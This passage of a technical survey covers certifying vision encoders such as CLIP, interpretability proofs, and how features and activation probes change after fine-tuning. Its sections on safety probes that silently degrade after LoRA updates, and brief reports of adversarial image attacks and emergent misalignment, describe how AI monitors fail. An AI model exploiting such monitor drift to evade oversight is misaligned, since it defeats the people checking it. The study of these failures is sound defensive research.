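Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid the problem by designing a network whose layers never increase the distance between two inputs. Its weight matrices are orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, and its other operations don't increase distances either. The product of the layers' constants is therefore 1, however deep the network is. Hu and colleagues trained versions with one and two billion parameters on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. The larger one classified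 57.0% of test images correctly, and 41.2% were both classified correctly and certified against changes of up to 0.14. A version trained for changes of up to 1 was correct on 41.0% and certified on 22.4%.

Size alone therefore no longer prevents certification. But this network has no attention layers, which are hard to limit in this way and which CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 all depend on. Hu and colleagues leave training on captioned images to future work, so CLIP does not yet have a certified replacement of this type.

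For encoders that already exist, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify a modified version. They add random noise to many copies of an image and average the resulting vectors. Averaging smooths out abrupt changes in the encoder's output, so they can prove a limit on how far the averaged vector moves. Their limit concerns cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. If $\hat S$ is a score between 0 and 1 for how well the encoder's output survives the noise, $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $e$ is the size of the change, the similarity to the original vector is at least

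$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\hat S) - \frac{e}{\sigma}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The guarantee is probabilistic, because they estimate $\hat S$ from 10,000 noisy copies of each image.

Xia and colleagues applied this to frozen copies of CLIP, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP. With noise of strength 0.5, the average radius within which similarity stays above 0.5 was 0.101 for CLIP and 0.134 for SigLIP 2. Adding a small network that removes noise before the encoder, and another that adjusts its output, raised these radii to 0.455 and 0.514. The certificate therefore covers the encoder combined with both networks and an averaging step, and a builder would have to install them all to benefit from it.

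The region the proof certifies is also probably several times smaller than the real safe region. With the extra networks, almost no CLIP image had a certificate for a change of 0.75, yet 98% kept a similarity above 0.5 under the strongest attack tested at size 2. A better attack might still succeed on more images.

Xia and colleagues also prove what a limit on the encoder implies for matching images with captions. The smoothed encoder still picks the same caption if the similarity to the original vector stays above a threshold. For the chosen caption and one competitor, the threshold is

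$$\gamma = \sqrt{1 - \frac{(a_1 - a_2)^2}{2(1-\rho)}}$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the image's similarities to the two captions and $\rho$ is the captions' similarity to each other. Suppose a photograph of the detergent bottle has a similarity of 0.30 to "a bottle of detergent" and 0.20 to "a bottle of milk", and the captions have a similarity of 0.7. The threshold is then 0.992. An encoder certificate that promises only 0.5 is of no use here. Working backwards from CLIP's average radius of 0.455, the typical guarantee is only about 0.89 even before anyone alters the image. For the choice of caption to have any certificate at that level, the gap between 0.30 and 0.20 would have to be about 0.36 instead of 0.10.

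The caption result works because choosing the nearest caption is a simple calculation. An assistant's language model is much harder to certify. It also usually receives patch tokens, while these certificates cover one vector for the whole image. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that certification suits individual perception components best. Certifying an entire assistant, including how it combines images with text and writes its answer word by word, remains a challenge.

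### What fine-tuning does to a certificate

All of these certificates assume that the encoder doesn't change. If its owner fine-tunes it, part of the certificate may still hold, provided the features don't move too far.

Let $f$ be the original encoder and $f^*$ the fine-tuned one. The classifier stays the same, and its answer for an image $x$ holds as long as its input lies within $R_F$ of $f(x)$. Now someone changes the image to $x'$, which differs from $x$ by at most $e$. The distance from the old vector to the new one is no greater than the sum of two steps, one caused by fine-tuning and one caused by the change to the image:

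$$\|f^*(x') - f(x)\| \le \|f^*(x') - f(x')\| + \|f(x') - f(x)\| \le d + L \cdot e$$

Here $d$ is the farthest that fine-tuning moves the vector of any image in the region around $x$, and $L$ is the original encoder's Lipschitz constant. The answer is safe as long as $d + L \cdot e$ is below $R_F$, so any change smaller than $(R_F - d)/L$ is permitted.

With $R_F = 0.5$ and $L = 2$, the limit on $e$ is 0.25 before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning moves the vectors by up to 0.1, the limit falls to 0.2. If it moves them by up to 0.5, the certificate no longer covers even an unaltered image. The classifier may still give the same answer, because fine-tuning may have moved the vector away from the boundary between two classes, but the old proof no longer guarantees it.

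The average drift over a set of test images cannot be used as $d$, because some images may drift much further than the average. Suppose the vectors of 99 images move by 0.05 each and the vector of the hundredth moves by 5. The average is about 0.1, and with that as $d$ the formula gives a limit of 0.2 for every image. But the hundredth image has no guarantee, because its vector has moved by ten times $R_F$. In general, when the average drift is 0.1, as many as a fifth of the images can have drifted by 0.5 or more.

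The largest drift in the test set isn't enough either, because the inequality uses the drift at $x'$, an altered image that probably isn't in any test set. An attacker may have chosen $x'$ because its vector moves a lot. Fine-tuning can also have the largest effect on the images that matter most. For example, fine-tuning an encoder on kitchen scenes may move the vectors of bottles much further than those of landscapes. Researchers have measured drift in fine-tuned versions of CLIP, but measurements on sampled images can't give a worst-case $d$.

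They can support a weaker claim. If the drift is below $R_F$ on 99% of a representative sample of unaltered images, fine-tuning probably leaves the classifier's answer unchanged on about 99% of such images in use. This claim concerns a failure rate and doesn't cover deliberate attacks.

Another option is to discard the old certificate and compute a new one. In Qu and colleagues' system, the customer could recompute $R_F$ at the new vector, and the provider could then run the search again with the new weights. A design like Hu and colleagues' doesn't need the search. If fine-tuning keeps the matrices orthogonal, the Lipschitz constant is still 1, so the claim about the component still holds. The classifier's margin may have changed, but one run of the system is enough to measure it. The new certificate shows that small changes to the image won't alter the answer, but not that the answer is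 the same as before fine-tuning.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

A Lipschitz certificate relies only on a limit on how sharply the encoder's output can change, not on knowledge of how the encoder works. A good explanation of the network might support a more informative proof.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on very small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each network receives four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and must output the largest. It has one attention layer with a single attention head, which determines how much weight each number gets. The networks process token sequences, as language models do, so the results apply to image encoders only by analogy.

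Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, examined one in detail and checked their explanation on the rest. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it, so the largest number usually receives the most weight. The network then copies whichever number received the most. The order of the numbers and the route that bypasses the attention head have little effect.

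Gross and colleagues wanted to prove a lower limit on each network's accuracy over all possible inputs. There are about 16.8 million sequences, so a computer can check them all. A shorter proof uses the network's structure to show that if the network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it is right on the others too. Still shorter proofs use the explanation. For example, because small numbers get so little weight, a proof can treat many of them as a group and assume the worst member each time. Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies, and the table gives the average results for some of them.

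| Proof strategy | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Group small numbers, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Also simplify two of the network's matrices | 2 million | 61.0% |
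| Simplify the matrices, with a cruder limit on the leftover error | 4 million | 0.0003% |

The networks are the same in every row, and their true accuracy is 99.92%. The lower figures reflect what each proof fails to capture. When part of a network has no explanation, the proof has to assume that part does as much damage as possible. Interpretability researchers usually test an explanation by setting the unexplained parts to zero or to an average value, which is a much less strict test.

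These worst-case assumptions can make a proof useless even when the explanation is nearly perfect. In the matrix that determines attention, one pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next, so keeping only that pattern approximates the matrix very accurately. But the matrix is a product of several smaller ones. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of those separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude above the actual error, and the proof gave no useful guarantee of accuracy. Multiplying the stretching limits of 24 layers causes the same problem. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

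The method can still show how good an explanation is. Among proofs of the same kind, the limits were tighter when the simplified description fitted the network better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for assessing explanations found by any other method. An accurate explanation should give a limit close to the network's real performance, and a simple one should keep the proof short.

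An image encoder would be much harder. The larger CLIP models have 24 layers, each with components that these small networks lack, so unexplained errors have many more chances to compound. It is also unclear what the proof should cover. Gross and colleagues could cover every input because their inputs were all the sequences of four numbers, but nobody can write down the set of all photographs that a kitchen robot might take.

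### Circuits with guarantees

Many explanations identify a circuit, a small part of a network that is supposed to produce a particular behaviour. Researchers usually check a circuit by switching off the rest of the network and comparing the circuit's output with the full network's on some sample inputs. The two outputs may still differ on inputs between the samples.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, find circuits whose outputs provably stay close to the network's for every input in a region. They join the network and a copy of the circuit so that both receive the same input, then use a verification program to prove a limit on the difference between their outputs. Starting with the whole network, they remove one component at a time and keep each removal only if the program can still prove that the difference is small enough.

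Hadad and colleagues tested this on small image classifiers and on a network for TaxiNet's task of estimating an aircraft's position from camera images. Only 9.5% of the circuits found by sampling matched the network throughout the region of small changes for TaxiNet, compared with 19.2% for handwritten digits, 27.6% for traffic signs and 46.5% for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. With the new method, every circuit matched on all four datasets. The circuits were only slightly larger, averaging 6.8 components instead of 5.8 for TaxiNet. But finding one took 180 seconds instead of a hundredth of a second, and about 50 minutes for CIFAR-10. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification programs can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

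Their construction might also help with fine-tuning. To find the worst-case drift $d$, a verifier needs to bound the difference between the original encoder and its fine-tuned version over a region of inputs. Putting these two encoders in place of the network and its circuit gives that problem. This could provide a bound on $d$ for a small encoder, which test images can't do, but it would run into the same limits on computation for an encoder the size of CLIP.

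A proof that a circuit matches the network doesn't show that the circuit is the only correct explanation. Hadad and colleagues give a toy example with six components, in which one component alone reproduces the network's output exactly. So does a pair of other components. Someone who found only the pair could prove that it was faithful and that neither component could be removed, yet miss the simpler explanation.

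Circuits can also depend on which example images the researcher chose. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) address this by running a circuit-finding method many times, each time on a random part of the example set. They keep components that appear in nearly every run, exclude those that almost never appear, and leave the rest undecided. They prove that adding, removing or replacing up to a certain number of examples would not change these decisions. If each run drops 90% of the examples at random and a component has to appear in more than 90% of the runs, the guarantee covers up to four such edits.

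The method works with larger networks, including ViT-B/16, which has the same general design as CLIP's image encoder. In a circuit for recognising African crocodiles, it kept components that respond to teeth and left out unstable ones that respond to birds. In experiments, the certified circuits were also more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of images, but the guarantee doesn't cover this. The proof covers only which components belong to the circuit. It doesn't limit the difference between the circuit's output and the network's, so it can't replace Hadad and colleagues' proof.

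### Why a label is not yet a predicate

Neither kind of circuit proof establishes what a component means. To use an interpretability finding as a component claim, someone has to turn a label such as "the printed word MILK" into a predicate, a condition that is either true or false for every input. For a feature, the natural candidate is that its activation exceeds some threshold exactly when the word is in the image. But the activation can exceed the threshold when the word is absent, or stay below it when the word is present.

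Suppose a robot's camera takes 10,000 pictures, and 100 of them contain a misleading label. The feature exceeds the threshold on 90 of those 100 and on 1% of the other 9,900, which makes 99 false alarms. Fewer than half of the 189 detections are therefore right, and the robot still misses 10 labels. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more labels. People name the feature based on its strongest activations, which don't show how often it misses a label or raises a false alarm.

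The label may also describe the wrong property. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model whose training data mention only male doctors. A neuron that leads the model to choose masculine words might respond to doctors or to men, and no example from those data could show which. The MILK feature would be ambiguous in the same way if the word appeared mostly on white cartons in the study's images.

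Lee and colleagues also describe a case from real language models, in which researchers used chat-formatted text to find a feature for refusing requests. The feature did not generalise to ordinary web text in the same model. A label therefore needs a stated set of inputs for which it holds, just as a certified radius does.

The sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error is a further problem, because it affects a proof in the same way as drift from fine-tuning. A proof about a classifier's answer for the reconstructed vector carries over to the original vector only if the error is smaller than $R_F$. If an autoencoder explains 90% of the variance in the vectors, the typical error is still about 32% of a vector's typical distance from the mean, because the error's length scales with the square root of the unexplained 10%. A classifier would need an unusually wide margin to tolerate an error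 that large.

Two autoencoders trained on the same vectors can produce different dictionaries. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as having reappeared in another dictionary if that dictionary contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This is a generous test, since it allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees between the two directions. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

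The unstable features mattered less to GPT-2's predictions. Removing them did little harm, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable ones. They also tended to respond to superficial patterns. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable features, compared with 11% of stable ones. A feature for one printed word might be similarly superficial, but someone would have to check this in an image encoder because GPT-2 works only with text.

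Claims about a feature's error rates can survive seed dependence, because once a researcher has fixed a direction and a threshold, anyone can measure those rates, whether or not another autoencoder would have found the same direction. But seed dependence undermines any claim that the dictionary is complete. The unstable features in different dictionaries occupy much the same subspace, but its effective dimension is about 60% of the full space's, which is too large to isolate a single concept.

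For the kitchen robot, the dictionary's completeness matters. Removing the MILK feature doesn't prove that the encoder has stopped passing on the word, because directions missing from the dictionary may also carry it. A more direct check is to train a new probe on the vectors after the removal. If the probe can still recover the word, the robot's controller might be able to as well.

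## Comparisons before and after fine-tuning

Nobody can yet prove how far fine-tuning moves the vectors of an encoder as large as CLIP, so researchers run a sample of images through the encoder before and after fine-tuning and check whether what held for the old vectors still holds for the new ones. The results depend heavily on what they measure.

### Three measures of change

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar two sets of vectors for the same images are. Each row of a matrix $X$ is the original encoder's vector for one image, and the same row of $Y$ is the fine-tuned encoder's vector for that image. After subtracting the average vector from each set,

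$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is close to 1 if the two encoders agree about which images resemble each other, and 0 if the two sets have no linear relation.

Rotating all the vectors together leaves CKA unchanged. Suppose one coordinate records how much an image looks like milk and another how much it looks like detergent, and fine-tuning swaps the two. CKA between the old and new vectors is exactly 1, but a probe that reads the old milk coordinate now detects detergent. CKA can also stay high when a single concept is lost. If a vector of 512 numbers varies equally in all 512 directions, erasing one direction lowers CKA only to 0.999.

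The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures how poorly a sparse autoencoder trained on the original vectors reconstructs the new ones. It is the total squared reconstruction error divided by the total squared distance of the new vectors from their average. FVU is 0 if the reconstruction is perfect, 1 if the autoencoder does only as well as giving every image the average vector, and above 1 if it does worse. Like CKA, FVU can miss the swap, because an autoencoder with one direction for milk and another for detergent still reconstructs both.

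Feature overlap is the share of an image's active features that stay active after fine-tuning, averaged over images. It does detect the swap, because a photograph of milk now activates the detergent feature. But it ignores how strongly each feature is active. It is also uninformative when FVU is high, because the features that a badly fitting dictionary assigns to a vector may not describe it.

### Fine-tuning all of CLIP's image encoder

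Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, applied all three measures to a CLIP encoder with 16-pixel patches. They added a linear classifier to the encoder and trained both on ImageNet for ten passes through the data. Their sparse autoencoder describes each final image embedding from the original encoder, a vector of 512 numbers, using exactly 16 of 2,048 features. They then applied the same autoencoder to several fine-tuned versions.

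| Version of the encoder | CKA with original | FVU | Feature overlap | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on four related test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| Weight averaging | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| L2 penalty | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| SAE-FT | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 82.9% | 64.6% |

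The accuracy figures for standard fine-tuning and weight averaging come from earlier publications, so the training runs behind them may differ slightly from those behind the other columns.

After standard fine-tuning, only about three of the 16 features active on a typical image were still active. The old dictionary reconstructed the new vectors worse than a single average vector would have. Labels for the original CLIP's features would therefore not have been usable on this encoder.

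This was hard to see from accuracy. Accuracy rose by 13 points on ImageNet and hardly changed on average across the related test sets, which include sketches and deliberately difficult photographs. With two other encoders, standard fine-tuning did lower the average on the related sets, from 72.0% to 65.2% for a larger CLIP and from 71.8% to 60.5% for SigLIP 2.

Morelli and colleagues describe the low overlap as the erasure of about 80% of the encoder's concepts, but their dictionary, with an FVU of 1.28, fits too poorly to show which concepts are present. There is also some evidence against a loss that large. A CLIP encoder fine-tuned in the standard way averaged 83.1% accuracy on four other sets of everyday images when it used the original text vectors, compared with 86.7% before fine-tuning. If most of the concepts had been lost, or the whole space had rotated, the old text vectors would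 have matched the new image vectors very badly.

Both results can be true because choosing a caption depends only on which text vector is closest, while reconstruction depends on the whole vector. If fine-tuning adds the same offset to every image's vector, at right angles to all the text vectors, the ranking of captions stays the same but the dictionary may fit badly. A finding about how images match captions can therefore still hold after fine-tuning even if a finding about features does not. However, the four datasets contain common objects such as cars and dogs, so they don't test whether the encoder still treats a printed word as it did before fine-tuning.

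Weight averaging and the L2 penalty are two ways to limit the change. Weight averaging (WiSE-FT) averages each weight's values from before and after fine-tuning. It brought the vectors much closer to the originals, but more than half of the features active on an image still changed.

The L2 penalty adds a term to the training loss proportional to the squared distance between an image's new vector and its original one. It kept the overall geometry almost identical (CKA was 1.00) and FVU almost unchanged, but overlap was only 0.67, meaning that about five of the 16 active features on a typical image had been replaced. Some of these may have been weak features that narrowly fell out of the top 16, since overlap counts weak and strong features equally. But if a builder relies on the claim that a feature is active whenever a word appears in the image, that claim fails when the feature drops out,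 however narrow the margin.

### Penalising new features

The last row of the table is Morelli and colleagues' own method, SAE-FT, which uses the dictionary during training to restrict how the features change. It works as follows:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the original encoder's image vectors, then freeze it.
2. For each training image, compute the original vector $r^0$ and the current vector $r$. Pass both through the autoencoder to get their feature strengths, $s^0$ and $s$.
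3. Penalise any change in the vector that the dictionary can't express. This penalty is $\|(r - r^0) - W(s - s^0)\|^2$, where the matrix $W$ turns feature strengths back into a vector.
4. Penalise the strength of every feature that is active in $s$ but was inactive in $s^0$.
5. Add both penalties to the usual classification loss, and update the encoder and classifier.

Because the autoencoder always activates exactly 16 features, discouraging new features also protects the old ones, though their strengths can change freely. In one example, the original CLIP misclassified a pirate ship as a schooner. Its strongest feature responded to schooners, and a weaker one responded to pirate ships. After SAE-FT, both features were still active, but the pirate-ship feature was stronger and the model classified the image correctly.

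SAE-FT preserved more features than the L2 penalty, with an overlap of 0.78 instead of 0.67. It was 0.1 points more accurate on both ImageNet and the related test sets, which is no more than the variation between training runs. It outperformed the L2 penalty on photographs from wildlife cameras at new locations, where its F1 score, which balances missed animals against false alarms, was 38.1 compared with 34.7. The two methods tied on satellite images. The extra computation took about 5% of the training time. The results depend on the dictionary's settings. Raising the number of active features from 16 to 32, with no other adjustment, lowered accuracy on the deliberately difficult photographs from 52.6% to 46.3%.

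If a builder reuses a study of the original encoder, its claims about which features are active on a given image have a fair chance of still holding after SAE-FT. However, an overlap of 0.78 means that three or four features per image differ. Claims that depend on a threshold, such as "the image contains the word if the activation is above 5", are less reliable because SAE-FT allows activation strengths to change.

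The penalties also apply only to the final image embedding. The patch tokens that LLaVA uses can change a lot as long as the later layers still produce roughly the same final embedding. Preserving an encoder's representations at one interface therefore doesn't imply that they are preserved at another.

### Adaptation with learned prompts

Lim and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about CLIP. They found that most of the improvement from adapting it to a new task came from concepts it already had. The adaptation changed which concepts counted towards which class.

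Lim and colleagues studied MaPLe, which leaves all of CLIP's pretrained weights unchanged. It adds a few tokens to the input and early layers of both the image encoder and the text encoder, and trains only those additions, using a small number of examples per class. They applied their sparse autoencoder to the second-to-last layer before and after adaptation. For each class in 11 datasets, they ranked the features by how many patches activated them, then compared the top features in the two rankings.

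On a dataset of flowers, fine-tuning raised accuracy on the training classes from 56.3% to 88.1%. An average of 10.8 features per class ranked highly both before and after, and only about 0.01 per class entered or left the top group. The exception was EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, which look very different from most photographs on the web. Accuracy on EuroSAT rose from 42.6% to 73.1%, while 6.9 features per class stayed in the top group, 4.1 entered it and 0.5 left.

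Lim and colleagues tested whether the same features now had a different effect by keeping only a few of the top features for each class. The adapted model often gave the right answer from these features where the original gave a wrong one. This is probably partly because MaPLe's extra tokens can move the text vectors for the class names towards features that the image encoder already produces. The extra tokens may also change the computation in the image encoder's last layer, after the point where the autoencoder takes its input.

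These results are compatible with Morelli and colleagues' because the two studies tested different interventions. Standard fine-tuning on ImageNet changed every weight in the image encoder over more than a million images, whereas MaPLe changed none of those weights. Lim and colleagues left full fine-tuning to future work. Their comparison is also less sensitive to change, since a ranking pooled over all the images in a class can stay the same while the features on each image change. So their finding doesn't show that a fully fine-tuned CLIP still uses its old concepts.

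An encoder can largely keep its features without frozen weights. The L2 penalty allowed every weight to change, and it kept the geometry almost intact while accuracy on ImageNet rose by 14.5 points. Adding prompts to an encoder with frozen weights makes it slightly different from the one that was studied, because the extra tokens alter the vectors of all the others. A developer who reports a "frozen" encoder therefore has to mention any learned prompts, since preservation is automatic only without them.

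### Dictionaries for chat models

Researchers have compared language models before and after fine-tuning in more ways than they have compared image encoders. The numbers don't apply to image encoders, but the methods and the ways they fail might.

In 2024, sparse autoencoders trained on the base version of Mistral-7B transferred surprisingly well to its chat version. When their reconstructions replaced the vectors at a middle layer, the chat model predicted text almost as well as it did with an autoencoder trained on its own vectors. The same was true of a small Qwen model. Both results excluded tokens with unusually long vectors, which made up fewer than 1% of the total and were mostly start-of-text markers and line breaks. The base model's autoencoder reconstructed these so badly that the errors spread to other tokens. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of average behaviour, but a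 component claim would also have to exclude them from its stated inputs.

The transfer failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, where the base and chat weights differ by an unusually large amount. For Mistral, further training on 5 million tokens of text adapted the old dictionary to the chat model, including the unusual tokens. Training a dictionary from scratch took 800 million. This suggests that each builder could update the old dictionary instead of training a new one or assuming that the old one still fits. However, someone would then have to check whether the old labels still apply to the updated features.

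A crosscoder avoids choosing one model's dictionary as the standard. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. For each input it computes a single set of feature strengths, and each feature has two directions, one for each model:

$$x_{\text{base}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad x_{\text{chat}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

If both directions are long, the two models share the feature. If the base model's direction has almost no length, the feature seems to be new in the chat model.

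That inference can be wrong. Training usually penalizes each feature in proportion to its strength multiplied by the combined length of its two directions. When a concept is present but faint in the base model, shrinking its base direction to zero may reduce the penalty more than it increases reconstruction error. The concept then looks new even though the base model already had it. This happened in 2025 with crosscoders for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, and replacing the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features avoided much of the problem. A crosscoder could in principle compare the public SigLIP encoder with the fine-tuned version inside Gemma 3, but each pair of encoders needs a newly trained crosscoder, which takes up some of the effort that reuse was meant to save.

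### Probes that go stale

Some developers use probes to monitor language models, for example to flag harmful requests. If they update the model after training a probe, the probe may stop working without any visible sign. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested this on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B with probes that detect harmful requests, private information and high-stakes situations, and that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

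The measure was AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one. Guessing scores 50 points and a perfect probe scores 100. Duan tested two main kinds of update. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. LoRA fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to each of several weight matrices.

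After quantization, 1.9% of the 840 combinations of probe, layer and update lost at least 5 points, and none fell below 70. After LoRA fine-tuning, 43% lost at least 5 points and about one in seven fell below 70. Merging LoRA's corrections into the weights instead of keeping them separate made no difference. After QLoRA, which fine-tunes a quantized model, 54% lost at least 5 points, but this figure can't be fairly compared with LoRA's because QLoRA was trained only on safety data, while the LoRA figure averages over general, safety and privacy training.

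The updated models kept most of the information but encoded it in a different direction. When Duan trained new probes on these models, the probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also repaired the old probes without labelled examples, by running the same prompts through both versions of the model and fitting a map from the new vectors back to the old ones. Privacy probes that had fallen by 13 to 15 points returned almost exactly to their original scores.

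A repair like this would be attractive for image encoders, since anyone can run a public encoder and its fine-tuned version on the same unlabelled photographs. It has the same limits as the probe. The map lets an observer read the vectors again, but the rest of the system still receives the unmapped ones. If the builder's argument for sufficiency depends on the old vectors, the builder has to make it again for the new ones.

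Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found that very little fine-tuning is enough to degrade probes. They trained probes to separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. Ordinary probes lost 8.0 to 9.8 points on the 3-billion-parameter model and 4.8 to 8.1 on the 7-billion-parameter model. Quantization alone lowered their performance by up to 3.6 points on the smaller model and at most 0.3 on the larger one.

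These losses are hard to reconcile with Duan's results, because both studies drew their prompts from the same collection. In Duan's experiments, probes for this distinction were the most stable, and only 8% lost 5 points or more. The two studies used different fine-tuning data and partly different models, and neither explains the gap. Still, the gap shows that a probe with a good record under one set of updates can fail under another.

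Bakker and Louizos also tested a probe that uses relations between vectors instead of the raw vectors. They described each new prompt by the angles between its vector and those of a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors. When this probe combined six layers, it lost 3.3 to 4.2 points on the smaller model and 0.1 to 1.2 on the larger one. The angles alone can't account for the improvement, because anchored probes that used a single layer lost 6.5 to 13.0 points on the larger model, more than ordinary probes did. The ordinary probes also used one layer each, so some of the benefit may come from combining layers.

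### Truth probes after persona training

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a lot without moving a probe's direction very far. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Charles Darwin, using 300 questions answered in character for each figure. The models took on the identity in 98% of tests and readily repeated beliefs from that figure's time that are now known to be false.

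Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe to separate true statements from false ones in the original model, then trained a new probe on each fine-tuned model and compared its direction with the original's. In their discussion they report a cosine similarity of about 0.97 (an angle of 14 degrees), but elsewhere they give an average of 0.82 across 15 figures (35 degrees). Only the first value is high enough to call the directions nearly parallel. The second may partly reflect the retraining itself, since 1,600 statements don't determine a unique direction in a space with thousands of dimensions.

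The vectors for the false beliefs also stayed close to those for other false statements. On a scale where 0 is a typical false statement and 1 a typical true one, they rose by only 0.05. When someone challenged these models, they stood by the false belief 14% of the time.

Other kinds of training moved the direction much further. Sturgeon and colleagues tested a more intensive form of character training, in which a model learns to prefer in-character answers and then trains on descriptions of itself as the character. The similarity between old and new probes fell to 0.40. It was about 0.58 for models with "emergent misalignment", in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful material, such as bad medical advice, leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects.

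In the character-trained models, the old probe did not detect a real change. A new probe placed modern facts that the historical figure would have rejected closer to the false statements than before. Consistent with this shift, the models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. Someone who had kept using the old probe might have concluded that the models still treated those facts the same way.

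### What predicts survival

The number of weights that change is a poor guide to whether a finding still holds. Quantization alters nearly every weight but barely affected most probes, because its designers aim to keep the model's outputs the same. LoRA degraded many probes, even though it trains comparatively few numbers. The size of the change probably matters, as the failure on Gemma 2B suggests, but so does whether anything in the training discourages the vectors from shifting. The amount of training data is also an unreliable guide, since 256 examples were enough to lower some probes' scores by 8 points or more.

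The effect of fine-tuning on a probe also depends on the property the probe reads. In Duan's experiments, privacy probes lost 5 points or more in 57% of tests, the highest rate of the four properties. Duan suggests that small details, such as whether a text contains a particular phone number, may occupy directions that vary little and are easily displaced by fine-tuning. Some of the fine-tuning also trained the models directly on handling private information. If the same holds for images, a feature for one printed word might be more fragile than one for a broad category such as "kitchen". Nobody has tested this on the MILK feature.

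Duan could partly predict which probes would fail from facts available before the update, such as the layer, the kind of update and how well the original probe separated the two classes. For a kind of update that was not in the predictor's training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple table of averages. The predictions are useful for deciding which probes to check first, but they can't replace the checks. The study included only two models, so there is little evidence that the predictor would work on a third.

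There is little evidence about how the effects of fine-tuning vary by layer. LoRA damaged probes at most of the depths that Duan tested, and QLoRA damaged them most in the middle layers. For CLIP, Morelli and colleagues measured only the final embedding, on which classification training acts directly. When a developer trains an encoder inside an assistant, the training signal reaches the encoder through the language model and the projector, and acts on the patch tokens. None of these comparisons covers that case, which is the most important one for assistants with fine-tuned encoders. Measuring it would require a set of images, the public encoder and the assistant's version of the encoder.

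A study can test whether the old dictionary still reconstructs the vectors, whether a feature keeps its meaning, or whether it keeps its effect. The results can differ within one model. For example, Lim and colleagues' features mostly kept responding to the same classes of image after adaptation, but they led to different classifications.

For the kitchen robot, these are three separate checks on the fine-tuned encoder. A low FVU on kitchen photographs would show that the dictionary still covers most of what the vectors contain. Counting misses and false alarms on labelled bottles would show whether the MILK feature still tracks the printed word. Only running the robot with the feature removed would show whether the removal still prevents the robot from confusing detergent with milk.

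## Experiments that replace or steer the encoder in assistants and agents

Researchers can test how a change to the encoder affects an assistant's replies by running the whole system, including the projector and the language model. Comparing only the encoder's vectors before and after the change doesn't show how the rest of the system uses them. Some researchers replace the encoder with one that has a useful property and test whether the assistant gains that property too. Others steer single features in the encoder's vectors and compare the assistant's replies.

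### A robust CLIP in an unchanged assistant

An attacker can change a photograph too slightly for anyone to notice and still make an assistant describe something that isn't there. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CLIP to resist such changes, then put the new encoder into two existing assistants, LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, without retraining anything else.

This only works if the new encoder produces vectors similar to the old one's on ordinary images, because the projector and language model were trained with the old vectors. An earlier method, TeCoA, did not ensure this. It trained CLIP to match altered ImageNet images with the right label sentences, so the vectors for anything outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes could drift. It also scored matches by cosine similarity, which depends only on the vectors' directions. A vector could therefore double in length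 without changing the training loss, but LLaVA's projector would then receive numbers twice as large.

Schlarmann and colleagues' method, FARE, uses no labels. For each training image $x$, it minimises

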